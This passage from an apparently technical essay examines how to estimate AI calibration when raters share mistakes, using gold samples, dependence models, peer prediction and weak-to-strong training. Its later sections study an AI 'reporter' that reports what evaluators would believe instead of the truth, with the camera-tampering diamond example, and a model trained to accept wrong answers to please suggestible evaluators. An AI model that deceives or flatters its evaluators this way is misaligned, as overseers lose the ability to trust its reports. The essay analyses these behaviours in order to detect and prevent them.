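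Hossain and colleagues' result for the strongest judges might also hold for experts. Experts make fewer mistakes than novices, but the mistakes they still make could be mostly ones their whole field shares. Testing this would require questions on which the expert consensus is known to be wrong.

### Models that allow for dependence

Several kinds of model drop the assumption of independence. A random-effects model gives every item a hidden score, s, that pushes all the raters' verdicts in the same direction. In Keddie and colleagues' version, a test detects an infected patient with probability

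1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(α + βs)))

where α sets the test's typical accuracy and β sets how strongly it responds to the score. If β is zero, the tests are independent again. If β is 1 and the test detects a typical patient 65% of the time, its chance of detection is between 48% and 78% for the middle half of patients. Uninfected patients have their own α and β.

This model removed most of the bias in the simulation when it assumed the correct pattern of dependence. Even when the blood tests were independent, allowing for dependence made the estimates for those tests only slightly less precise. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for dependence among infected patients even when researchers are unsure that it exists. The most general version of the model was harder to fit and gave convergence warnings in 3–13% of simulated datasets.

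The model also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. An incorrect answer that almost all raters accept gets the same verdicts as a correct one, so the model's estimate of how many such answers there are depends on the assumed shape of the curve's tail, which we can't check from the verdicts. Keddie and colleagues assume exactly two classes, and they note that estimates can be biased if there are more.

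Fixed-effect models instead add a separate term for each pair of raters thought to share errors. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* explains that these terms can push probabilities below zero or above one unless the researcher constrains them, and that simple formulas for the constraints rarely exist for more than two tests. The researcher also has to choose which pairs to include, because including every pair usually leaves the model with too many unknowns to identify. Okkaoglu and colleagues' results show that the usual checks for making this choice are unreliable.

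Ising models, which come from the physics of magnetism, do include every pair. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, apply them to AI judges. For correct and for incorrect answers, the probability of a set of verdicts A₁, A₂ and so on is proportional to

exp(sum over judges of hⱼAⱼ + sum over pairs of wⱼₖAⱼAₖ)

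The number hⱼ represents judge j's own tendency to accept answers, and wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to accept the same ones. If the wⱼₖ are the same for correct and incorrect answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant judges. If they differ, the rule must also depend on which judges agree.

In their three-judge example, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and judge 2 usually votes differently. When judge 1 rejects an answer and the other two accept it, a method that assumes the judges err independently gives the answer a 96.8% chance of being correct, even when given every judge's exact error rates. The true chance is 3.8%, because judges 2 and 3 almost never accept together when an answer is correct.

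Balasubramanian and colleagues then fitted the models to the verdicts of six AI judges without using labels. The Ising model with separate pair terms for each class was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed independence. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on whether a passage answers a question, from 72% to 79% on toxicity, and from 61% to 68% on whether a summary is correct. They did not measure whether the resulting probabilities were calibrated, and they acknowledge that their theory covers the ideal rule but not yet the approximate algorithm they used to fit it.

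Such models need many verdicts on each answer. With three raters, the version with separate pair terms has 13 unknowns, but the verdicts give only seven independent numbers. With four, it has 21 unknowns and 15 numbers. The counts first match at five raters, with 31 of each, but few projects have the same five people judge every answer. Even matching counts do not guarantee a unique solution.

Even with enough raters, a better model of dependence can't fix the example at the start of this section. The raters who go by appearance are already independent within the classes "looks right" and "looks wrong", so the simplest model already fits their verdicts perfectly. To estimate how many answers look right but are wrong, the developer needs some information about which answers are correct. A small amount may be enough. A summary from the US National Institutes of Health describes follow-up work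 by Dodd and Albert in which gold-standard results for a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed pattern of dependence.

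## What further evidence can tell truth from shared error?

More verdicts from the same raters can't reveal the mistakes they all make. The most direct alternative is a gold sample, a set of answers that the developer has checked by a more reliable method than ordinary verdicts, such as slow expert review.

Even a small gold sample can expose shared error. When three of the raters who go by appearance accept an answer, the Dawid–Skene model estimates a 99.9% chance that it is correct, but the true figure is 82.5%. If the developer picks 30 such answers at random and checks them properly, about five will be wrong on average. The chance of finding no errors is about 0.3%.

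### How many answers to check

Measuring the raters' error rates takes more work than detecting a problem. With n incorrect answers, the 95% margin of error on the false-acceptance rate, a, is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). If a is 0.20, a margin of 0.05 requires about 246 incorrect answers. To find that many, the developer has to check about 2,460 answers if the model is right 90% of the time.

That margin is still wide for answers that are probably wrong. Suppose raters accept 27% of a group of answers, and the developer knows that b = 0.90. The true chance of being correct is 0.10 if a = 0.20, but 0.12/0.75 = 0.16 if a = 0.15, and 0.02/0.65 = 0.03 if a = 0.25.

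Checking this group directly would take fewer gold labels. About 139 would be enough to estimate its share of correct answers to within 0.05, without any assumption about the raters. But the developer would have to repeat this for every confidence band, while one estimate of a and b can be used for every band in which those rates hold.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out when correcting an imperfect judge's verdicts takes fewer gold labels than checking answers directly. If p is the overall share of correct answers and verdicts are free and unlimited, correction saves gold labels only if

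p(1 − p)(b − a)² > [p√(b(1 − b)) + (1 − p)√(a(1 − a))]²

With half the answers correct and the raters from the worked example (a = 0.20, b = 0.90), both sides equal 0.1225, so correction saves no gold labels. With the rates that Kaufman and colleagues measured among programmers, correction needs about 17 times as many gold labels as checking directly.

Choi and colleagues also had eight language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Correcting the judges' verdicts took fewer gold labels than direct checking in only 6 of the 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many gold labels as direct checking. When most answers are right, a judge can look accurate by accepting nearly all of them.

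### Using verdicts and gold labels together

A developer can combine many verdicts with a few gold labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare ways of doing this, treating an AI judge's verdict as a faulty measurement of a human label. One way, prediction-powered inference, takes the acceptance rate for the whole batch and subtracts the difference between the acceptance rate and the share correct in the gold sample. If raters accept 55% of all answers, and their acceptance rate in the gold sample is 5 points above the share correct, the method estimates that 50% of all answers are correct.

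A more precise method uses the gold sample to estimate what share of accepted answers and what share of rejected answers are correct, then applies those shares to the whole batch. With the worked example's raters, this method needs about half as many gold labels as direct checking, provided that half the answers are correct and there are plenty of verdicts. With the programmers' error rates, it needs only about 6% fewer.

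Neither method requires a and b to be constant or raters to err independently. The gold sample measures the net effect of all the raters' mistakes, including the shared ones. To measure calibration, the developer would apply the method within each confidence band.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. They treated the human choices as the truth, kept a random 10% of them as the gold sample, and used two AI judges for the rest. In the worst cases, the 90% intervals from the judges' uncorrected verdicts missed the true rate in all 1,000 random splits. The efficient methods' intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. The correction formula from the earlier section gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, out of a possible 1.

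However, the judges were weak, with b − a between 0.14 and 0.46. The standard formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so the AI verdicts seem to have added little.

### Why the sample must be random and recent

Suppose a developer checks 200 of 8,000 answers and finds 160 correct. The other 7,800 could all be wrong or all be right, so based on these checks alone, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 2% to 99.5%. If the developer chose the 200 at random, the 95% interval for overall accuracy is about 74% to 86%.

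Sending experts only the answers on which raters disagree would miss most shared errors, because raters who share a mistake usually agree. Developers can instead sample within confidence bands, if they choose answers at random within each band and weight the bands by their size. The confidence needn't be calibrated. In Choi and colleagues' simulations with GPT-5.5's answers, the typical error in the estimate of overall accuracy from 200 labels was 2.5 percentage points when they spread the labels in proportion to band size, and 4.6 points when they gave each band the same number. Equal numbers may still be better for measuring calibration in the smaller bands.

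Another shortcut is to check only the answers that raters accept, but this doesn't reveal how many correct answers they rejected. Chang and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Multi-Agent Screening*. Three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. The experts never see the other 800, so the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers. Counting how often the reviewers selected the same papers can narrow this range, but only with an assumption, such as that they tend to find the same papers. In that case, the small overlap between their selections implies that they missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so they found at most 44%.

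A random audit of 192 of the 800 papers needs no such assumption. It estimates, to within 50 papers and with 95% confidence, how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed. Adding reviewers doesn't increase the number of papers that must be audited.

Chang and Zhang also prove that adding reviewers can't replace an audit. If the reviewers' only evidence of the truth is a cue they share, such as whether an answer looks right, no way of combining their verdicts can reduce the error rate below a fixed floor. The floor is 12.5% for the raters who go by appearance when half the answers are correct.

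A gold sample goes out of date when the model changes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters' false-acceptance rate on one set of story questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after the model was trained on human approval. A gold sample from before training would contain none of the new, more persuasive wrong answers. Checking about 65 incorrect answers from each version of the model gives an 80% chance of detecting a change that large, so a small check after each round of training is practical. Measuring the new rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 350 incorrect answers.

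### When the experts err too

Gold labels often come from human experts, who also make mistakes. Choi and colleagues show that an expert's errors distort the results in the same way as a rater's. If the developer knows the expert's error rates, the same correction works, but estimating those rates requires a still more reliable source, such as a set of answers that several experts have settled together. Auditing more answers doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the experts' error rates.

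It matters a great deal whether experts and raters make the same mistakes. Suppose half the answers are correct, raters have a = 0.20 and b = 0.90, and an expert accepts every correct answer but also 5% of incorrect ones. The developer treats the expert's labels as the truth and uses them to estimate a and b:

| Expert's mistakes | Estimated a | Estimated b | Corrected chance when the true chance is 0.10 |
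|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the raters' mistakes | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.105 |
| Only on answers that also fool the raters | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.150 |

The expert is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second, some of the raters' mistakes count as correct verdicts, which makes the raters look more accurate than they are. Choi and colleagues' correction for judges assumes the kind of error in the first row. A developer choosing between two experts should therefore consider both how often each expert is right and whether each expert works from different evidence than the raters.

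### Outcomes, tests and proofs

Some answers can be checked without an expert's judgment. Forecasts can be compared with what happened, a computer can run a program against tests, and Lean can check a proof. People still choose the questions and write the tests, so some errors remain, but the labels no longer depend on whether an answer persuades anyone.

A developer can mix such answers into the raters' work to measure a and b, assuming that raters err at the same rates on questions nobody can check. The developer can also train the model's confidence on outcomes and hope that its calibration carries over to other questions.

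There is some evidence that calibration learned on one set of questions carries over to others. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score. This reward improved calibration on the kinds of question used in training and on others, while rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions that language models had written from news articles. The model's calibration also improved on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that gains from training on resolved events persisted on 293 independently written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

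When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model for accuracy alone, its Brier-style score was worse than if it had always given a confidence of zero. With the Brier reward alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Combining the two rewards cut this to about 4%.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard recalibration methods made the ECE worse on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, although a new method still worked. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration transfers best between tasks that call for similar thinking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, with one training method, adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.62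 to 0.98 in mathematics, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 in general reasoning.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how well training transfers between fields. Models read related experimental results and estimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, and the researchers compared each estimate with the result of a withheld experiment. The hypotheses concerned drug effects on cancer cells, genes that cancer cells depend on, and genetic variants linked to human traits. A model trained on two of these fields and tested on the third kept between 26.3% and 70.0% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score. Its calibration carried over to the third field, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not.

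The calibration result may be partly due to the design. Half the hypotheses in every field were true, so a constant confidence of 0.50 would have had no calibration error. If only one in ten were true, the same confidence would be off by 0.40.

All these tests used answer keys or recorded outcomes. They make it plausible that some calibration would transfer to questions only people can judge, but measuring that transfer would take a gold sample of those questions.

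### Asking raters what other raters will say

Raters may know more than their verdicts show. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg often also know that most people will get it wrong.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote. To find the right answer, they choose the one that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

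They also prove that votes and confidences alone can't settle a question, even with unlimited respondents who reason perfectly. Their example compares two questions about state capitals. For Philadelphia, everyone starts with a 7/12 chance that the answer is yes, and knows that 20/21 of people would vote yes if it were and 2/3 if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, someone who votes yes should have a confidence of

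(7/12 × 20/21) ÷ (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

For Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, the starting chance that it is the capital is 1/3. If it were the capital, 2/3 of people would vote yes, compared with 1/6 if it weren't. A yes voter's confidence is again 2/3, but the predicted vote shares differ. On Philadelphia, a yes voter expects a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 86%, and a no voter expects 71%. On Columbia, a yes voter expects 50% and a no voter expects 25%.

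| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so no method that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. The predictions distinguish the two questions. In this model, an answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is incorrect. People aren't sure which is the case, so their predictions of its vote fall between those two levels. On average, they therefore underestimate the vote for the correct answer.

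This requires people to have a reasonable idea of how others would vote in both situations. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites psychological evidence that people use their own answer as a clue to what others will say. The guarantee also depends on the available evidence. If that evidence is misleading, the rule selects the answer that best fits it, which may be wrong.

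In tests on 490 yes-or-no items, including trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general-knowledge questions, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which left the rule few chances to overturn the majority.

The rule works only if some raters recognize the error. All 12 people with teaching experience accepted the mistake about meiosis, so "incorrect" got no votes and could not be surprisingly popular. The rule can also fail when there are more than two options, a problem that accept-or-reject verdicts avoid. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives a three-answer example in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong.

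The rule gives a better label for calibration than the majority vote does, but it does not give a probability. A developer who trained on the rule's labels would still need a gold sample to find out how often they are wrong.

### Can raters' own confidence help?

Raters' stated confidence could reveal which kinds of answer mislead them. In *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020) use confidence scores to estimate error rates that vary by item. They assume that each score is the true probability that the label is right, given the item. Their method also needs anchor points. It was intended partly for labels from neural networks, which produce scores automatically.

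For human raters, that assumption presupposes much of what the developer wants to find out. Among answers with a 0.10 chance of being correct, the worked example's raters accept 27%, and only a third of the accepted ones are correct. Raters would have to give each acceptance a score of 0.33, but someone who accepts an answer is unlikely to say they are only 33% sure of it. The programmers were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A developer could use a gold sample to calibrate raters' scores, but without one the scores offer little protection against raters' confident mistakes.

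### Reporting a range

A developer with none of this evidence can still report how far off calibration could be for each assumed limit on shared error. For the raters who go by appearance, let u be the share of incorrect answers that look right and v the share of correct answers that look wrong. The corrected confidence c equals u + (1 − u − v)p, so the true chance of being correct is

p = (c − u)/(1 − u − v)

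The developer can't learn u or v from the verdicts, but can set a limit on both and work out every value of p that fits. The table shows the results for a batch in which half the answers have a corrected confidence of 0.30, the other half have 0.90, and the noise-corrected ECE is zero.

| Assumed limit on u and on v | True share correct at 0.30 | True share correct at 0.90 | ECE against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
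| 0% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.26–0.32 | 0.89–0.95 | 0–0.033 |
| 10% | 0.22–0.33 | 0.89–1.00 | 0–0.075 |
| 20% | 0.13–0.33 | 0.88–1.00 | 0–0.129 |

Collecting more verdicts doesn't narrow these ranges, because they reflect the developer's uncertainty about shared error rather than chance variation. Chang and Zhang recommend reporting intervals for the same reason. The developer has to justify the chosen limit, and 5% would be hard to justify for programming assertions when 90% of the programmers who saw one particular incorrect assertion accepted it.

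The table also assumes that u and v are the same at both confidence levels. Suppose 5% of all answers look right but are wrong, and all of them are in the upper group. The true share correct in that group is then 0.80, which is below every range in the table, and the ECE against truth is 0.05. Training on approval could produce this pattern, so it is safer to set separate limits for high-confidence answers.

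## Can a model report the truth where its raters were wrong?

A language model may have information its raters lack. Nine in ten of the programmers who saw one incorrect assertion accepted it, but a model that can trace the code might detect the error. If a developer trained this model's confidence on the programmers' verdicts, would the model give the assertion high or low confidence?

If an assertion is in the training data, the best-scoring confidence is about 0.90, whatever information the model has about the truth, because a proper scoring rule rewards predicting the raters' verdicts. The training loss does not constrain the model's confidence in assertions that nobody has judged. That confidence depends on how the model generalises, which depends on its earlier training and its design.

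### Two reporters with the same training loss

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted video. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. A system that correctly predicts the faked picture must represent the tampering somewhere, but the people watching see only a diamond.

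To get at that knowledge, a developer could train a second output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would supply the training answers for simple cases where they can tell what happened. This training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. An honest reporter translates what the system represents into human terms, so it would report the theft. The other kind, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that the diamond is safe. The more general term is evaluation simulator, a model that reports what its evaluator would judge correct instead of what it believes is true.

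If people mislabel any of the training cases, the simulator fits the labels better than the other reporter because it copies the mistakes. If they make no mistakes, the two reporters have the same training loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of them training would produce.

When the output is a confidence, the honest reporter gives its estimate of the chance that an answer is correct, while the simulator gives the rate at which raters would accept the answer. Honesty doesn't guarantee calibration, because the model's beliefs may be wrong. The model that estimated a 62% chance of solving open conjectures and solved a tenth of them may have been reporting its beliefs honestly.

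### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both observations in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their setting, a model answers questions and earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. An answer is honest if it is the one the model considers most probable.

Their first theorem rests on two main premises:

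- **The evaluator makes learnable mistakes.** On some training question, given everything the model can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth.
- **The model is optimal.** It earns the highest expected reward available, and it keeps doing so when conditions change.

On that question, the evaluator's likely answer scores higher than the likely truth, so every optimal model gives the evaluator's answer. Calling this dishonest also requires showing that the model doesn't believe the answer. To show this, the proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that a system can perform optimally under many changes of conditions only if it has learned an accurate model of its environment.

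The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels thousands of short programs as correct or incorrect and gets every one right. Later, the developer wants the model to judge programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The policies "say whether the program is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" perform equally well in training and differ only on the later programs. If the training procedure doesn't favor one over the other, the model may learn to simulate the engineer.

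The word "impossibility" in the title overstates this result. The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't estimate how likely the simulator is. It also doesn't cover procedures that favour honest models based on something other than their answers, such as their internal activity. The result is still a problem for developers, because no amount of testing on questions that the evaluator judges correctly can distinguish the two policies.

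The proofs also assume that the model and its developers use the same variables to describe the world. Friedl and colleagues do not address the harder case in which the model's concepts have no human equivalent.

### What follows for probabilities

Friedl and colleagues consider models that assert a single best guess rather than give probabilities. If p is the true chance that an answer is correct, the honest best guess to the question "is this answer correct?" is yes when p is above one half. The simulator's best guess is yes when the acceptance rate, a + (b − a)p, is above one half.

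| Raters | True chances at which the best guesses differ | True chances at which the probabilities differ |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.20, b = 0.80 | None | All except 0.50 |
| a = 0.20, b = 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.50 | All except 0.667 |
| a = 0.51, b = 0.74 (the programmers) | 0 to 0.50 | All except 0.662 |

Friedl and colleagues note that a model may still have an incentive to be honest if the evaluator's mistakes are unpredictable noise. The first row shows this for best guesses, because symmetric errors don't change which verdict is most likely. They do still distort a confidence trained on the verdicts. So for probabilities, the first theorem needs only the much weaker premise that wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections don't cancel out, even if the mistakes aren't predictable on any particular answer.

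Probabilities can also be more informative than best guesses. In the third row, raters are more likely than not to accept each answer, so a simulator that gives best guesses always predicts acceptance, which doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If error rates are constant, a simulator that gives probabilities still ranks the answers correctly, and a developer who knows the rates can correct its confidence.

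The second theorem applies here almost unchanged. If every training verdict is right, both reporters are calibrated to truth on questions of the same kind. Suppose the developer then moves to harder questions, where raters would accept 60% of incorrect answers and 95% of correct ones. For an answer with a 0.30 chance of being correct, the honest reporter gives 0.30 and the simulator gives 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.705. An excellent calibration score on the easy questions is no evidence about which reporter the developer will get.

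A few hard answers would be enough to distinguish an honest reporter from the simulator, if someone can establish whether those answers are true. Of 20 answers given a confidence of about 0.70, roughly 14 should be correct if the reporter is honest and its beliefs are calibrated, and roughly six if it is the simulator.

### Can a model fail to learn its raters' mistakes?

Real models aren't optimal, and a model that can't represent a mistake can't copy it. Li and Cai (2026) show this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for linear models trained with squared error on a supervisor's labels. The trained model, or student, inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 6 in the world where it can represent the largest component of the supervisors'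 error, and 3 in the world where it can't.

In an invented example, raters judge answers that use a sound or an unsound method and are plain or polished, with all four combinations equally common. The raters accept 90% of correct answers, 10% of incorrect plain answers and 80% of incorrect polished answers. One student model can represent both method and polish, and the other can't represent polish.

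| Answer | True chance | Student that represents polish | Student that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Sound, polished | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Unsound, plain | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.585 |
| Unsound, polished | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.585 |

The more capable student ranks unsound polished answers above sound plain ones. The limited student gets the order right, so it has corrected a mistake in its training labels. But its confidence in unsound answers is almost twice what it should be, and its ECE against truth is 0.148, only a little better than the other student's 0.178.

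The limited student can't do better because both students have a mean confidence of 0.70, the overall acceptance rate, while only 55% of the answers are correct. If a student can shift all its confidences by the same amount, minimising the Brier score will make its mean confidence equal the acceptance rate, because otherwise a shift would lower the loss. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and the share correct, because overconfidence in some bands can cancel underconfidence in others when calculating that gap, but not when calculating the ECE. So filtering can remove a bias towards polish but not the raters' overall leniency. In the earlier example of a model trained on human approval, raters accepted 72.6% of answers and half were correct. A student that fitted those verdicts would have an ECE of at least 0.226, however much it filtered.

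A developer also can't tell from the labels whether filtering has helped. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical labels and identical students. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Telling the worlds apart requires some labels known to be right. The number required depends on how much about the supervisors remains unresolved, not on the size of the student. These results cover linear students, such as a final layer fitted to a fixed network, but not the retraining of a whole language model.

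I doubt that many real developers can rely on limited capacity to stop a model from learning its raters' errors, because a large language model can certainly represent how polished an answer is. A more promising possibility is that the model can represent both truth and rater error, but learns truth more readily because it already has a concept of it.

### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model as the fallible rater. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and a strong model trained on correct labels was recovered. If the small model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 90% with correct labels but scores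 75% with the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to judging answers.

These scores measure accuracy, and the extra term could easily make calibration worse because it pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. The weak model had learned from correct labels on roughly balanced tasks, so it probably had little overall leniency for the student to inherit. The researchers also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, though they held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks.

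Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human errors may be harder for a strong model to avoid copying than a small model's errors. First, a strong model may have no ready-made concept of a small model's mistakes, but it was trained on a great deal of human writing and can probably predict human mistakes well. Second, the strong model's original training data included human-level answers to tasks like those in the experiments, which may have made its abilities unusually easy to bring out.

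Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study calibration directly. For yes-or-no questions, their theorem amounts to

|student's ECE − teacher's ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

where d is the average disagreement between the two models' probabilities, measured as the extra log loss the student incurs by not matching the teacher. Training on the teacher's labels tries to bring d to zero, and at zero the student has exactly the teacher's ECE.

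The theorem also applies when the teacher is the raters' acceptance rate. In the earlier batch, with a = 0.20 and b = 0.90, that rate has an ECE of 0.1275 against truth. A student that gave the true chances would have d = 0.084, and at that d the bound allows any ECE from 0 to 0.41. So disagreeing with the raters is necessary for good calibration but doesn't guarantee it.

In experiments with small GPT-2 and Pythia models, stronger students tended to have a larger ECE. Longer training brought both their accuracy and their ECE down towards the teacher's. Copying the teachers improved the students' calibration because the teachers were well calibrated. They had ECEs of 0.049 and 0.042 after training on the dataset's own labels. Those labels record which of two responses people preferred, so the experiments can't test what happens when the preferences are mistaken. If the teachers were lenient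 raters, closer copying should make calibration to truth worse.

### Choosing which labels to trust

A developer can also discard weak labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network that uses a weak teacher's internal activity at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. They then train a stronger student on only the highest-scoring answers.

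On general-knowledge questions, a teacher that was right 52.6% of the time supervised a much larger student. The student reached 87.1% accuracy with filtered labels, 87.0% with correct labels and 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels. Across eight pairings on such questions, filtered labels did as well as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two. Filtered labels did much worse than correct ones in some chess tests, where one student scored 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

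The small network's scores are probabilities of being correct, and their calibration matters more here than the students' accuracy. After training on one general-knowledge benchmark, the network had an ECE of 0.03 on others. After training on one set of mathematics problems, it had ECEs of 0.11 and 0.14 in two tests. Performance got worse when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

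These results all depended on correct labels for the first benchmark. They are further evidence that confidence learned from checkable questions can transfer, but they don't show that a model can overcome raters' wrong verdicts without such labels. The errors came from small models, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Extending the method to human raters isn't straightforward, because a developer can't read a rater's internal activity. The network would have to use the answer, or the internal activity of the model that wrote it.

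### Looking for the truth without any labels

If training on verdicts makes a model imitate its raters, a developer might instead use unsupervised elicitation, which uses no verdicts and tries to extract what the model already represents as true. One such method, contrast-consistent search, presents each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It then looks for a direction in the model's internal activity along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property because a claim and its denial can't both be true, but many other features have it too.

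Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this and related methods on school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added a distracting feature to a randomly chosen solution, so the feature carried no information about which was right:

- When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
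- When one solution had extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- When one solution was in a different tense, most stayed within 2 points.

The professor's opinion probably interfered most because it was the feature most prominent to the model. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. These methods avoid raters' verdicts, but that helps little if they find an authority's opinion, or perhaps a popular misconception, instead.

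The same study also tested confidence by mixing mathematics solutions with political claims that are not objectively right or wrong, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and political claims in between. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but were about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics.

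The researchers measured this with "relative confidence". In an equal mixture of mathematics and political scores, this is the share of the total variance that comes from variation among the mathematics scores. It approaches 1 if the political scores cluster around the average mathematics score, and equals 0.5 if the two kinds of score have identical distributions. Every method without correct labels for the task scored below 0.6. If the two averages are equal, the variance of the political scores was therefore at least two-thirds that of the mathematics scores. A developer who turned these scores into probabilities would have little basis for telling a well-founded 0.95 from an arbitrary one.

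Even here, Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to choose which layer of the network to read and to decide which end of the direction meant "true". The second choice is the mirror-image problem again. They also tried combining several directions and adding labelled examples from an easier task. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. The researchers warn that in real use, where nobody has the correct labels, such a method could fail without anyone noticing.

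### Telling the model who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues keep the faulty feedback but attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they describe to the model a better evaluator than any in the data and hope that its behaviour changes to suit that evaluator.

In their main test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Half the answers were wrong. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, from 33% to 100% in training, and a more suggestible evaluator gave a larger reward for accepting a wrong answer. The researchers then tested the model with a suggestibility of 0%:

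| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Same rewards, no description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Same rewards, correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column appears to give shares of all answers, because the untrained model's two figures add up to 100%. If so, that model accepted nearly every wrong answer. The improvement also varied greatly between runs. In six of nine, the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it remained about as agreeable as before.

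The rewards make this test easier than it first seems. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. Without a description of the evaluator, both choices earned the same reward on average, so the model had no incentive to change. With a description, rejecting wrong answers earned more whenever the stated suggestibility was below 67%, which covers half the training range. Training therefore directly rewarded the model for being truthful with stricter evaluators, and the 0% setting extended a pattern it had already learned.

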